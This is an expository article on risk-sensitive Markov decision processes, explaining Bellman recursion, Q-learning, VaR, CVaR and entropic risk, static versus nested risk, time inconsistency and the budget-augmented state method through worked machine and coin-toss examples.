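# Approximate dynamic programming for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes: state-space growth and sampling efficiency

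## What are Markov decision processes, dynamic programming and risk measures?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes a system's state and picks an action. The system then moves at random to a new state, and the decision-maker receives a reward. Engineers and operations researchers use MDPs to run reservoirs, store electricity and restock warehouses. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward. A risk-sensitive MDP uses the same model, but its aim also accounts for the size or likelihood of bad outcomes. Jiang and Powell (2017), in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, give inventory stock-outs and the failure of a high-value asset as cases where the average is a poor guide, because the events that matter are rare and very costly.

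Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP exactly by working backwards from the last step. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) is the family of methods for problems where that calculation is too large or the probabilities it needs are unknown.

### States, actions, policies and returns

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on earlier history.

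The horizon $T$ is the number of decision steps. The return is the total reward over the horizon,

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and it is a random quantity, even when the decision-maker follows a fixed rule. Such a rule is a policy. The most general policy may use the whole history of states and actions, and may choose at random. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the state. Problems without a last step usually carry a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ and keeps the sum finite.

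Most of what follows uses a small example, a workshop with one machine that is either good or worn. At each step, the owner either runs the machine or services it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good with probability 0.9, worn with probability 0.1 |
| Good | Service | 7 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 10 or −10, each with probability 0.5 | Worn after the 10; good after the −10, which pays for a replacement |
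| Worn | Service | 2 | Good |

### The Bellman recursion

Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. Nothing remains to earn after the last step, so $V_T(s)=0$. For earlier steps,

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\big].$$

This is the Bellman recursion. It trades the immediate reward against the value of the state where the action is likely to lead.

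In the machine example with $T=2$, only the immediate reward counts at the last step. In the good state, running earns 10 and servicing earns 7, so $V_1(\text{good})=10$. In the worn state, running earns 0 on average and servicing earns 2, so $V_1(\text{worn})=2$. One step earlier, running a good machine is worth $10 + 0.9\times 10 + 0.1\times 2 = 19.2$ and servicing it is worth $7+10=17$, so running is better and $V_0(\text{good})=19.2$. Running a worn machine is worth $0.5\,(10+2)+0.5\,(-10+10)=6$ and servicing it is worth $2+10=12$, so servicing is better and $V_0(\text{worn})=12$. These eight calculations identify the best of the sixteen deterministic Markovian policies.

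Dynamic programming works for the mean because the expected total reward equals the expected first reward plus the expectation of the later steps' average value. Quantiles and CVaR cannot be broken up this way, so the recursion fails for them. Remembering the past also gives no advantage when the goal is to maximise the mean. In the discounted, infinite-horizon case, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every history-dependent policy from every starting state.

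### From tables to samples

The numbers $V_t(s)$ form a value table, with one entry per state and step. The table for the machine has four entries. In larger problems, both computing and storing the table become difficult. Each entry requires an exact expectation, which means known transition probabilities and a sum over all possible next states, and the table must hold an entry for every state. ADP replaces the exact expectation with samples, or the table with a fitted function that has a modest number of adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Many methods do both.

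Q-learning is the model case of the first replacement. Its table holds a value $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After observing a single transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big].$$

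The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman recursion, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. Suppose the current estimate for running a good machine at step 0 is 15. The owner runs it, collects 10 and finds it worn, and the best estimate from there is 2. With $\eta=0.1$ and no discounting, the new estimate is $0.9\times 15+0.1\times 12=14.7$. The true value is 19.2, so this unlucky sample has moved the estimate further from it. Over many visits the good and bad samples average out, and the owner does not need to know that the chance of wear is 0.1.

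Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and every action is tried infinitely often in every state. The step sizes for each state-action pair must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as they do when $\eta = 1/(n+1)$ at the $n$th visit. The result extends to undiscounted problems that are certain to end, including finite-horizon problems if the step number is part of the state. The proof assumes that the values are stored in a lookup table, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. The second replacement, of the table by a fitted function, therefore lacks this guarantee.

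### Measuring the risk of a return

A risk measure turns a random return into a single number for ranking policies. The simplest is the expectation. Two plans for a good machine with $T=2$ show how the others differ. Under the first, the owner runs the machine, then takes whichever action is best on average at the last step. The return is 20 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. Under the second, the owner services the machine and then runs it, and the return is 17 with certainty.

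**Value-at-risk** (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is a quantile, the level that the return falls below with probability about $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf\{x : \Pr(X\le x)\ge \alpha\}.$$

The probability that the first plan returns 12 or less is only 0.1. This is below $\alpha=0.2$, so the quantile is the next possible value, 20. By VaR the first plan beats the second, and it would still do so if the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of 12. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming, because VaR does not measure how bad outcomes are beyond the threshold. VaR can also jump as $\alpha$ changes. For the first plan, the definition above gives 12 at a level of exactly 0.1 and 20 at any higher level up to 1.

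**Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. For the first plan at $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth consists of the whole 0.1 probability of getting 12 and another 0.1 taken from the 0.9 probability of getting 20. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(X) = \frac{0.1\times 12 + 0.1\times 20}{0.2} = 16,$$

which is below 17, and the second plan now wins. The calculation cuts the block of probability at 20 into two pieces. This is essential with discrete outcomes. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR would give 12, and averaging all those at or below it would give 19.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that both of these shortcuts lack properties that CVaR has.

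There are two other ways to write CVaR, and much of the work on risk-sensitive MDPs starts from one or the other. The first comes from an earlier paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, and for rewards it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-X)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(b-X)^+$ is the shortfall of the return below a target $b$, and zero if there is no shortfall. In the example, $b=12$ gives 12 and $b=16$ gives $16-0.4/0.2=14$. At $b=20$ the expression is $20-0.8/0.2=16$. Above 20 every outcome falls short, and each extra unit of target adds 1 and subtracts 5. The maximum is therefore 16, at $b=20$, which is the VaR. The formula is useful because, once $b$ is fixed, all that remains is an ordinary expectation.

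The second form describes an adversary who may change the probabilities within limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{q}\ \sum_i q_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

Here $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $x_i$, and the adversary can multiply it by at most $1/\alpha$, which is five when $\alpha=0.2$. The worst choice raises the probability of 12 from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for 20, so the mean is again 16. Grand-Clément uses this form to connect risk-sensitive MDPs with robust MDPs, where the decision-maker plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

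**The entropic risk measure**, also called exponential utility, is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big],\qquad \lambda>0.$$

The exponential gives low returns extra weight, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the measure approaches the mean, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome. For small $\lambda$, it is close to the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. It also has an adversarial form, in which the adversary may choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes but incurs a penalty for moving away from the true ones. The penalty is $1/\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen distribution is from the true one. The first plan scores 18.8 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 16.3 at $\lambda=0.5$, so the owner's preference switches to the second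 plan at about $\lambda=0.4$.

| Measure | Run first | Service first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2 | 17 |
| VaR, worst 20% | 20 | 17 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 16 | 17 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.5 | 16.3 | 17 |

Wang and Chapman (2021) point out in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that the level of a CVaR has a plain meaning, the share of worst cases, whereas the entropic parameter can only loosely be interpreted as a weight on the variance.

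*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed requirements for a sensible risk measure. For rewards, a coherent measure never falls when every outcome improves. Adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the measure, and multiplying the return by a positive constant multiplies the measure by it. The measure of a sum of two returns is also never below the sum of their separate measures. CVaR is coherent, but VaR can violate the last requirement. Suppose two independent machines follow the first plan and $\alpha=0.15$. Each has a VaR of 20, but the chance that at least one returns less than 20 is 0.19, so their combined VaR is 32, which is below the sum of their separate VaRs, 40. The entropic measure is not coherent because it does not scale in proportion to the return.

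### Signs and levels in the literature

Throughout, larger numbers are better and $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes. Many papers minimise a cost $C$, for which the bad outcomes lie at the top of the distribution. The translation is $X=-C$. Jiang and Powell, for example, write the CVaR of a cost at level 0.99 as

$$\min_u \Big\{\, u + \tfrac{1}{1-0.99}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-u)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Substituting $C=-X$ and $u=-b$ turns this into minus the reward formula with $\alpha=0.01$, so minimising it is the same as maximising CVaR over the worst 1% of returns. For VaR, the cost and reward definitions can differ at a jump. For the first plan at exactly 0.1, the cost definition gives 20 instead of 12.

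Other papers need only part of the conversion. Wang and Chapman use costs, but their $\alpha$ is already the share of worst outcomes, so only the sign changes. Their entropic parameter $\theta$ corresponds to $-2\lambda$, and negative values mean caution. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use rewards but define VaR at level $\alpha$ as the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) starts from an entropic risk where smaller is better, then ranks returns by its negative.

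### Static and nested risk

In an MDP the rewards arrive one after another, which leaves open where to apply the risk measure $\rho$. Write $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Static risk applies the measure once, to the whole return:

$$\rho\,(R_0+R_1+\dots+R_{T-1}).$$

Nested risk applies it at every step, to the reward plus the next step's risk value:

$$\rho_0\big(R_0+\rho_1(R_1+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(R_{T-1})\cdots)\big).$$

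The subscript on $\rho_t$ means that the measure uses the probabilities at step $t$, given what has happened so far. Nested risk is also called dynamic, iterated or recursive risk. Benyamine and colleagues caution that conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures a single random variable and can be used in either formula. The "conditional" in its name does not refer to the distinction between them.

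The two formulas agree when $\rho$ is the mean or the entropic measure, but they can differ widely when it is CVaR. Suppose each of two steps independently pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and take $\alpha=0.1$. The total is 0 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.81. Its static CVaR is $(0.01\times 0+0.09\times 10)/0.1=9$. In the nested calculation, each step has a CVaR of 0, so the nested value is 0. This equals the total when both steps pay nothing, which happens with probability 0.01, although the nominal level is 0.1.

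A nested risk measure can be less harsh than a static one. If the machine starts in the good state and the owner runs it when good and services it when worn, the return over three steps is 30 with probability 0.81 and 22 with probability 0.19. The static CVaR of this return at $\alpha=0.2$ is 22.4, while the nested value is 24. The static value is lower because it counts both early and late wear in the same worst fifth of outcomes, whereas the nested measure assesses them at separate steps.

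Timing therefore matters under nested risk. As Grand-Clément notes, two policies with the same distribution of returns can receive different values. In the two-payment example, the nested value would be 9 instead of 0 if both results became known together at the end. This dependence on timing makes a nested score hard to explain to someone who cares only about the final total.

What the nested form offers in exchange is a recursion on the original states,

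$$V_t(s)=\max_a\ \rho\big(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big),\qquad s'\sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),$$

which is the Bellman recursion with $\rho$ in place of the expectation. It also gives time-consistency. If two plans are identical up to some date, and one is riskier than the other from that date on whatever has happened, then it is riskier today as well. Jiang and Powell cite a theorem of the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure of a stream of costs has the nested form. They adopt that form for their own algorithm, a relative of Q-learning that updates one state at a time, and suggest mixing the tail measure with the ordinary mean at each step so that the extremes do not entirely dictate the policy.

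## Why does the ordinary recursion fail for quantiles and CVaR?

The Bellman recursion summarizes everything that may happen after the next step as one number per state. This is safe if those numbers are enough to compute the score of the whole return and if raising one of them never lowers that score. The mean meets both conditions, but quantiles and CVaR meet neither.

### The tower property

Let $S_1$ be the state after the first step. The mean of the return $X$ satisfies

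$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid S_1]\,\big].$$

Expectation has the tower property, which means that averaging within each state and then averaging the results gives the overall average. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) illustrates this with a road where traffic is normal with probability 0.9 and busy with probability 0.1. The journey takes 10 in normal traffic, and in busy traffic all times from 20 to 80 are equally likely. Averaging over all journeys gives 14. Averaging within each traffic condition gives 10 and 50, and $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 50$ is again 14. The entropic risk measure has the same property.

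CVaR does not. Long journeys are the bad outcomes here, so at $\alpha=0.5$ CVaR is the average of the slowest half. That half contains every busy journey and enough normal ones to make up the rest, which gives

$$\frac{0.1\times 50+0.4\times 10}{0.5}=18.$$

In the two-stage calculation, the slowest half of the busy journeys averages 65 and the normal ones still take 10. The slowest half of the resulting distribution averages $(0.1\times 65+0.4\times 10)/0.5=21$. The results differ because the first stage discards the faster busy journeys, which also belong to the slowest half overall.

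The recursion fails for quantiles in the same way. Only 5% of all journeys take longer than 50, so the 95% quantile is 50. Within busy traffic, the 95% quantile is 77. Since traffic is busy more than 5% of the time, taking the quantile within each traffic condition and then across conditions gives 77 instead of 50.

### A coin followed by a choice

Wrong scores matter when they change the ranking of policies, and a two-step problem shows that they can. A fair coin pays 0 or 5, and both outcomes lead to the same state. The player then chooses between a certain payment of 3 and a fair gamble on 0 or 8. The table gives the scores of the four deterministic policies at $\alpha=0.5$, where VaR is the median.

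| After 0 | After 5 | Returns (probability) | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 3 (½), 8 (½) | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 5, 8, 13 (¼ each) | 6.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 (¼), 8 (¾) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Safe | Gamble | 3 (½), 5 (¼), 13 (¼) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The best policy for CVaR gambles after 0 and plays safe after 5. The worst half of its outcomes averages 4, with a quarter of all outcomes at 0 and another quarter at 8. Playing safe after 0 would put the whole worst half at 3, which lowers the average to 3. After a 5, playing safe already brings the total to 8. Gambling there would put some outcomes at 5, inside the worst half, and others at 13, where the extra money does not raise CVaR.

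The state is the same after either coin result, so a policy that depends only on the state must be the same after both. Randomising does not help, because if the player gambles with probability $p$ whatever the coin paid, CVaR is $3-p/2$, which is at most 3. The player can reach a CVaR of 4 only by remembering the coin result.

A backward recursion on CVaR starts at the last step, where the safe payment has a CVaR of 3 and the gamble 0, so it picks the safe payment and ends with 3. A recursion on the median does the same for the same reason. Always gambling, the best policy that ignores the coin, already does better, with a median of 5.

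In this example, replacing the best policy's gamble after 0 with a certain payment of 0 lowers the CVaR of the whole return from 4 to 0. A recursion that stores only CVaR loses the information needed to detect this drop, because the gamble and the payment both have a CVaR of 0.

### Which objectives the recursion can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined the limits of the unaugmented recursion. They consider an idealised algorithm that stores the full distribution of future returns for every state and, working backwards, picks the action whose distribution scores highest on the objective. If this algorithm fails for an objective, a version that stores less information will also fail. They show that the algorithm succeeds in every MDP only if the objective has two properties.

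The first is independence, which requires that mixing two distributions with the same third distribution must not reverse their order. CVaR violates this in the coin example. On their own, the safe payment has a CVaR of 3 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0. When each is mixed equally with a certain 8, which is the total after a 5 and a safe payment, the safe payment's CVaR stays at 3 but the gamble's rises to 4. The median also violates independence, since the safe payment's median stays at 3 while the gamble's rises from 0 to 8.

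The second requirement, translation, is that adding the same amount to two returns must not reverse their order, because the recursion chooses an action without taking into account what the player has already earned. CVaR meets this requirement, but the probability of reaching a target does not. Suppose the player wants a total of at least 8. Only the gamble can reach it if the player has earned nothing so far, but the safe payment is certain to reach it if the player has already earned 5.

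Marthe and colleagues' theorem covers finite-horizon MDPs without discounting and objectives that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. Under these conditions, the only objectives that the recursion can always optimise are the mean, the exponential utilities, and increasing transformations of these, which rank policies the same way. Quantiles are not continuous in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they violate independence, which rules them out anyway.

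The proof is short. By the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a continuous objective with the independence property ranks returns by the mean of some utility function $f$. Let $c(h)$ be the certain payment that the player finds exactly as good as a fair gamble on 0 or $h$. The translation property requires this indifference to persist when the player already has $x$, so for every $x$

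$$\tfrac12 f(x)+\tfrac12 f(x+h)=f\big(x+c(h)\big).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h=0$ leaves $f''(x)=\beta f'(x)$ for some constant $\beta$. The only solutions are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials.

The theorem concerns methods that must work in every MDP, so a recursion on CVaR may still find the best policy in a particular problem. If all the reward arrives at the end, the translation property imposes no restriction, and the ordinary recursion can optimise any expected utility. Evaluating a fixed policy is also easier than choosing one. A recursion that tracks both the mean and the second moment can compute the variance of a fixed policy's return, but choosing actions by variance at each state may not minimise the variance of the return.

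Benyamine and colleagues arrive at a similarly short list when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. Among monotone risk measures that depend only on the distribution, those compatible with dynamic programming are built from just the mean, the worst case and the best case. The entropic measure is excluded because it does not scale in proportion to the return.

### The recursion for exponential utility

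Marthe and colleagues trace the recursion for exponential utility to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. For rewards and a cautious decision-maker it reads

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\; -\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\lambda\,[\,r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\,]},\qquad V_T(s)=0.$$

It works because the exponential of a sum is a product. The player's earnings so far multiply the score of every available action by the same positive factor, so they cannot affect the choice.

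In the coin example, the gamble is worth 3.22 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.55 at $\lambda=0.2$. The player switches from gambling to the safe payment at about $\lambda=0.13$ after either coin result. No value of $\lambda$ makes it strictly best to gamble after 0 and play safe after 5, so exponential utility is a poor substitute for CVaR here.

Discounting makes the recursion depend on time. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the recursion has to use $\lambda\gamma^t$ in place of $\lambda$, and the decision-maker becomes less cautious as time passes. According to *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012), the optimal policies over an infinite horizon may then all be time-dependent. Without discounting, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal if the rewards all have the same sign.

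But an undiscounted infinite horizon can make the expected harm infinite, as Liu and Koenig show with a task that succeeds with probability ½ at each attempt. Each attempt costs 1, and under the chosen utility each extra unit of cost doubles the harm. Finishing after exactly $t$ attempts has probability $2^{-t}$ and harm $2^t$, so each $t$ contributes 1 to the expected harm, and the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite if each attempt costs 2, so the criterion can't distinguish the two cases, although the second is plainly worse and both finish with probability 1.

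### Time inconsistency

In the coin example, the player plans before the toss to gamble if the coin pays 0. Once it has paid 0, the CVaR of the remaining reward is 0 for the gamble and 3 for the safe payment, so a player who recalculates will switch to the safe payment. If the player does this every time, the policy becomes "always safe", and its CVaR before the toss is 3, compared with 4 for the original plan.

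This is time inconsistency, and it also violates the definition of time consistency based on comparing plans. The plan to gamble after a 0 and the plan to always play safe are identical after a 5, but the first is riskier after a 0. The first plan is therefore never less risky once the coin has landed, yet it has the better CVaR before the toss.

Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, give the usual principle that a policy designed at the first stage should not change at later stages. They call it rather vague because it does not specify which criterion the decision-maker should use later. The choice matters here because the inconsistency appears when the player applies the same 50% CVaR afresh to what remains. A player who instead keeps the original target of 8, and minimises the expected shortfall below it, will still want to gamble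 after 0. The budget method uses this idea.

Exponential utility can also produce a reversal, but only with discounting. Osogami compares two possible bills: a 0.3 probability of owing \$1,000 in one year and a 0.1 probability of owing \$2,000 in two years. With $\lambda=0.001$ per dollar and an annual discount factor of 0.92, the first bill is as bad today as a certain payment of about \$373, and the second is as bad as one of about \$367, so the decision-maker prefers the second. Just before the first year ends, the figures are \$415 and \$425, so the decision-maker now prefers the first, despite having learned nothing new about either bill.

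Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that a static criterion is at least questionable, because it makes decisions depend on events that can no longer happen. After the coin has paid 0, for example, the case for gambling rests on the returns that a 5 would have brought. One can reply that the player chose the plan before the toss, when both results were possible, and that the plan is still the best one as judged from that point. Which view is right depends on whether the decision-maker can commit to a plan and has reason to keep to it.

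Enforcing consistency can also lower the mean return. Defourny and colleagues give a two-step example in which the agent maximises the mean return, subject to at least a 50% chance that the return is positive. The best randomised policy earns 1.32 on average. If the agent imposes the 50% requirement separately at each intermediate state, backward recursion becomes possible and the mean falls to 1.29. For deterministic policies the mean falls further, from 1.12 to 0.92.

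### Nested risk

If the recursion does not fit the objective, one can change the objective. The crudest way is to apply a utility function to each step's reward separately and add up the results. Osogami gives an example of a preference that this method cannot represent. One option is to pay \$1,000 today. The other is to pay nothing with probability 0.9525, or else \$1,000 a day for 20 days. The second costs \$950 on average but carries a 4.75% chance of a \$20,000 bill, so a cautious person may well prefer the first. The method cannot capture this because it scores each payment separately and ignores how they accumulate. If the harm of a single \$1,000 payment is $u$, the total harm is $u$ for the first option and at most $20\times 0.0475\,u=0.95u$ for the second, so the second scores better whatever the utility function.

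Nested risk does account for it, because it applies the risk measure $\rho$ to the reward *plus* the value of what follows. Its recursion is the Bellman recursion with $\rho$ in place of the expectation. Jiang and Powell take this recursion from Ruszczyński (2010).

The recursion needs no tower property, since it defines the nested value instead of computing a score that someone has defined in another way. What it does need is monotonicity: if one random outcome is never worse than another, its risk value must not be lower. Suppose that some continuation, perhaps one that depends on the whole history, has the value $W(s')$ in each next state $s'$. By the definition of $V_{t+1}$, $W(s')\le V_{t+1}(s')$ in every one of them. Monotonicity then gives

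$$\rho\big(r+W(s')\big)\le\rho\big(r+V_{t+1}(s')\big),$$

so replacing the continuation with the best one in each state can't hurt. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that a policy using only the state and the step number is optimal, even against policies with perfect memory.

This covers VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure, because all are monotone. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, extend the result to continuous states and unbounded costs. They also assume that the measure is translation invariant, so that a deterministic reward adds directly to its value, and add conditions that guarantee a best action exists. For an infinite horizon with discounting, their first result requires a coherent measure and yields a stationary optimal policy. Osogami's conditions for discounted problems include positive homogeneity, which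 lets the discount factor be taken outside the risk measure.

In the coin example, the last step has a nested CVaR of 3 at the 50% level with the safe payment. The total is then 3 or 8, and the worse half gives 3. The policy with the best static CVaR has a nested value of 0, because the gamble it takes after a 0 has a CVaR of 0. Nested and static CVaR therefore rank the two policies differently.

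### The adversary at every step

The adversarial form of CVaR turns the nested recursion into a robust MDP:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\min_q\sum_{s'}q(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad 0\le q(s')\le\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\alpha},$$

where the probabilities $q(s')$ sum to 1. Bäuerle and Glauner establish this link for coherent risk measures in general, each with its own set of permitted probabilities. They regard it as a global interpretation of an objective that otherwise exists only as a recursion. The nested value is the best mean return that the decision-maker can secure when an adversary may distort the probabilities at every step.

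Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a complete path by at most $1/\alpha$. Under nested CVaR, this limit applies separately to each of the $T$ steps, so the adversary can multiply the path's probability by up to $1/\alpha^T$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and three steps, the maximum factor is 1,000 instead of 10.

Take three independent steps, each losing 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. For a single step, the worst 10% of outcomes is exactly the loss, so CVaR is −1. Nested CVaR adds up three of these and reports a loss of 3. For the static value, three losses have probability 0.001, two have probability 0.027 and one has probability 0.243. The worst 10% of outcomes includes all of the first two groups and 0.072 from the third, so the static loss is

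$$\frac{0.001\times 3+0.027\times 2+0.072\times 1}{0.1}=1.29.$$

The gap widens with the horizon.

| Steps | Mean loss | Static CVaR loss, worst 10% | Nested CVaR loss, 10% per step | Probability of a loss at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.29 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 0.0000000001 |

Over ten steps, nested CVaR weights an event of probability one in ten billion as if it were certain. A milder level at each step would reduce the gap, but there is no fixed conversion. In this example, matching the static value takes a level of about 23% per step over three steps and about 35% over ten. The three-step machine example also showed that nested CVaR is not always the harsher measure.

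### The case for each objective

Static CVaR suits a decision-maker who bears the consequences of the total and can stick to a plan. A reservoir operator who fixes a release rule for the season and answers for the season's total losses is in roughly this position. Its value is also easier to explain to an outsider than a nested value. Jiang and Powell interpret the nested value as the certain amount that the decision-maker would accept at each date in exchange for the uncertain future, but an outsider learns little from this about how often bad totals occur.

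The static objective is harder to defend when the decision maker cannot commit to a plan. If a new manager takes over each year and applies the same CVaR to the remaining years, nobody will carry out the original plan. In the coin example, the player then gets 3 instead of the promised 4. A nested objective gives a policy that later managers will want to continue. It also suits someone who distrusts the transition probabilities at every step, since the adversary represents that distrust. Over a long horizon, however, this distrust can compound until the policy guards against almost impossible sequences of bad luck.

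A recursion on the original states is faster to compute. Wang and Chapman compared static CVaR in simulations with exponential utility, whose recursion needs only the original states. For a thermostat with one state variable, exponential utility took 2 minutes and CVaR took 25 minutes on four processor cores. For a stormwater system with two state variables and 48 steps, exponential utility took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours on 30 cores, although the code was not designed for efficiency.

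## What must be added to the state to optimise a quantile or CVaR exactly?

In the coin example, the best policy for CVaR has to depend on whether the coin gave a reward of 0 or 5. The state could include the full history, but the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. For CVaR, it is enough to add one number to the state, the budget, which is a target for the return minus the reward received so far. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) proves this, using "average value-at-risk" to mean CVaR. Its method solves an ordinary MDP on the larger state space and then searches over a single number.

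### Fixing the target

The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Each policy $\pi$ gives the return $X$ a distribution, so the best achievable CVaR is

$$\max_\pi\,\max_b\Big\{\,b-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(b-X)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The two maximisations can trade places, because either order finds the largest value over all pairs of a policy and a target. This requires no convexity and no special structure in the MDP. Once $b$ is fixed, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall, so the best CVaR equals

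$$\max_b\Big\{\,b-\tfrac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(b-X)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Swapping the order of optimisation is harder to justify in the adversarial form of CVaR, because the decision-maker maximises over policies while the adversary minimises over probabilities. Exchanging a maximum with a minimum can change the value.

### Carrying the budget

The objective of the inner problem is the mean of a fixed function of the return. That function is not a sum of per-step rewards, so the ordinary recursion still fails. But past rewards affect the shortfall only through how much of the target remains. If the target is 8 and the player has earned 5, the final shortfall is the amount by which later rewards fall short of 3.

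The augmented state is therefore the pair $(s,b)$, where $b$ now stands for the remaining budget. After a reward $r$, the budget becomes $b-r$. Let $W_t(s,b)$ be the smallest expected shortfall from step $t$ onwards. At the end, any positive budget is the shortfall itself, and earlier values follow by working backwards:

$$W_T(s,b)=b^+,\qquad W_t(s,b)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-r(s,a,s')\big).$$

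This is the Bellman recursion for an ordinary MDP whose only cost is incurred at the last step. Of the two properties that Marthe and colleagues identified, independence holds once the target is fixed, because the objective is then a mean. The translation property is still missing, but the budget compensates by showing the decision-maker how much earlier steps have contributed.

A deterministic policy on the augmented state is enough for the same reason that a deterministic Markovian policy is enough for the mean. The probabilities of the next state and budget depend only on the current state, budget and action. By the standard theory, some rule that maps state, budget and step number to an action therefore does at least as well as every rule that uses more of the past. The augmented problem includes every policy of the original one, because the budget can be computed from the history and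 the starting target. Randomising cannot help for a fixed target, because the expected shortfall of a randomised policy is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does no worse.

With finitely many states and actions, a best action always exists. For continuous spaces, Bäuerle and Ott assume bounded costs, compact sets of actions and a continuity condition on the transitions.

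### The coin example solved

When the player chooses between the certain 3 and the gamble on 0 or 8 with a remaining budget of $x$, the expected shortfall is

$$(x-3)^+\ \text{for the safe payment},\qquad \tfrac12x^++\tfrac12(x-8)^+\ \text{for the gamble}.$$

The safe payment is better for budgets between 0 and 6, and the gamble is better above 6. At 6, both leave an expected shortfall of 3.

Suppose the starting budget is 8. After a 0, the whole 8 remains. The safe payment would leave a shortfall of 5 and the gamble leaves 4 on average, so the player gambles. After a 5, the remaining budget is 3. The safe payment covers it exactly, whereas the gamble would leave 1.5 on average, so the player takes the safe payment. The expected shortfall before the toss is $\tfrac12\times4+\tfrac12\times0=2$, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the value is

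$$8-\frac{2}{0.5}=4.$$

This matches the best CVaR found earlier by comparing all four deterministic policies.

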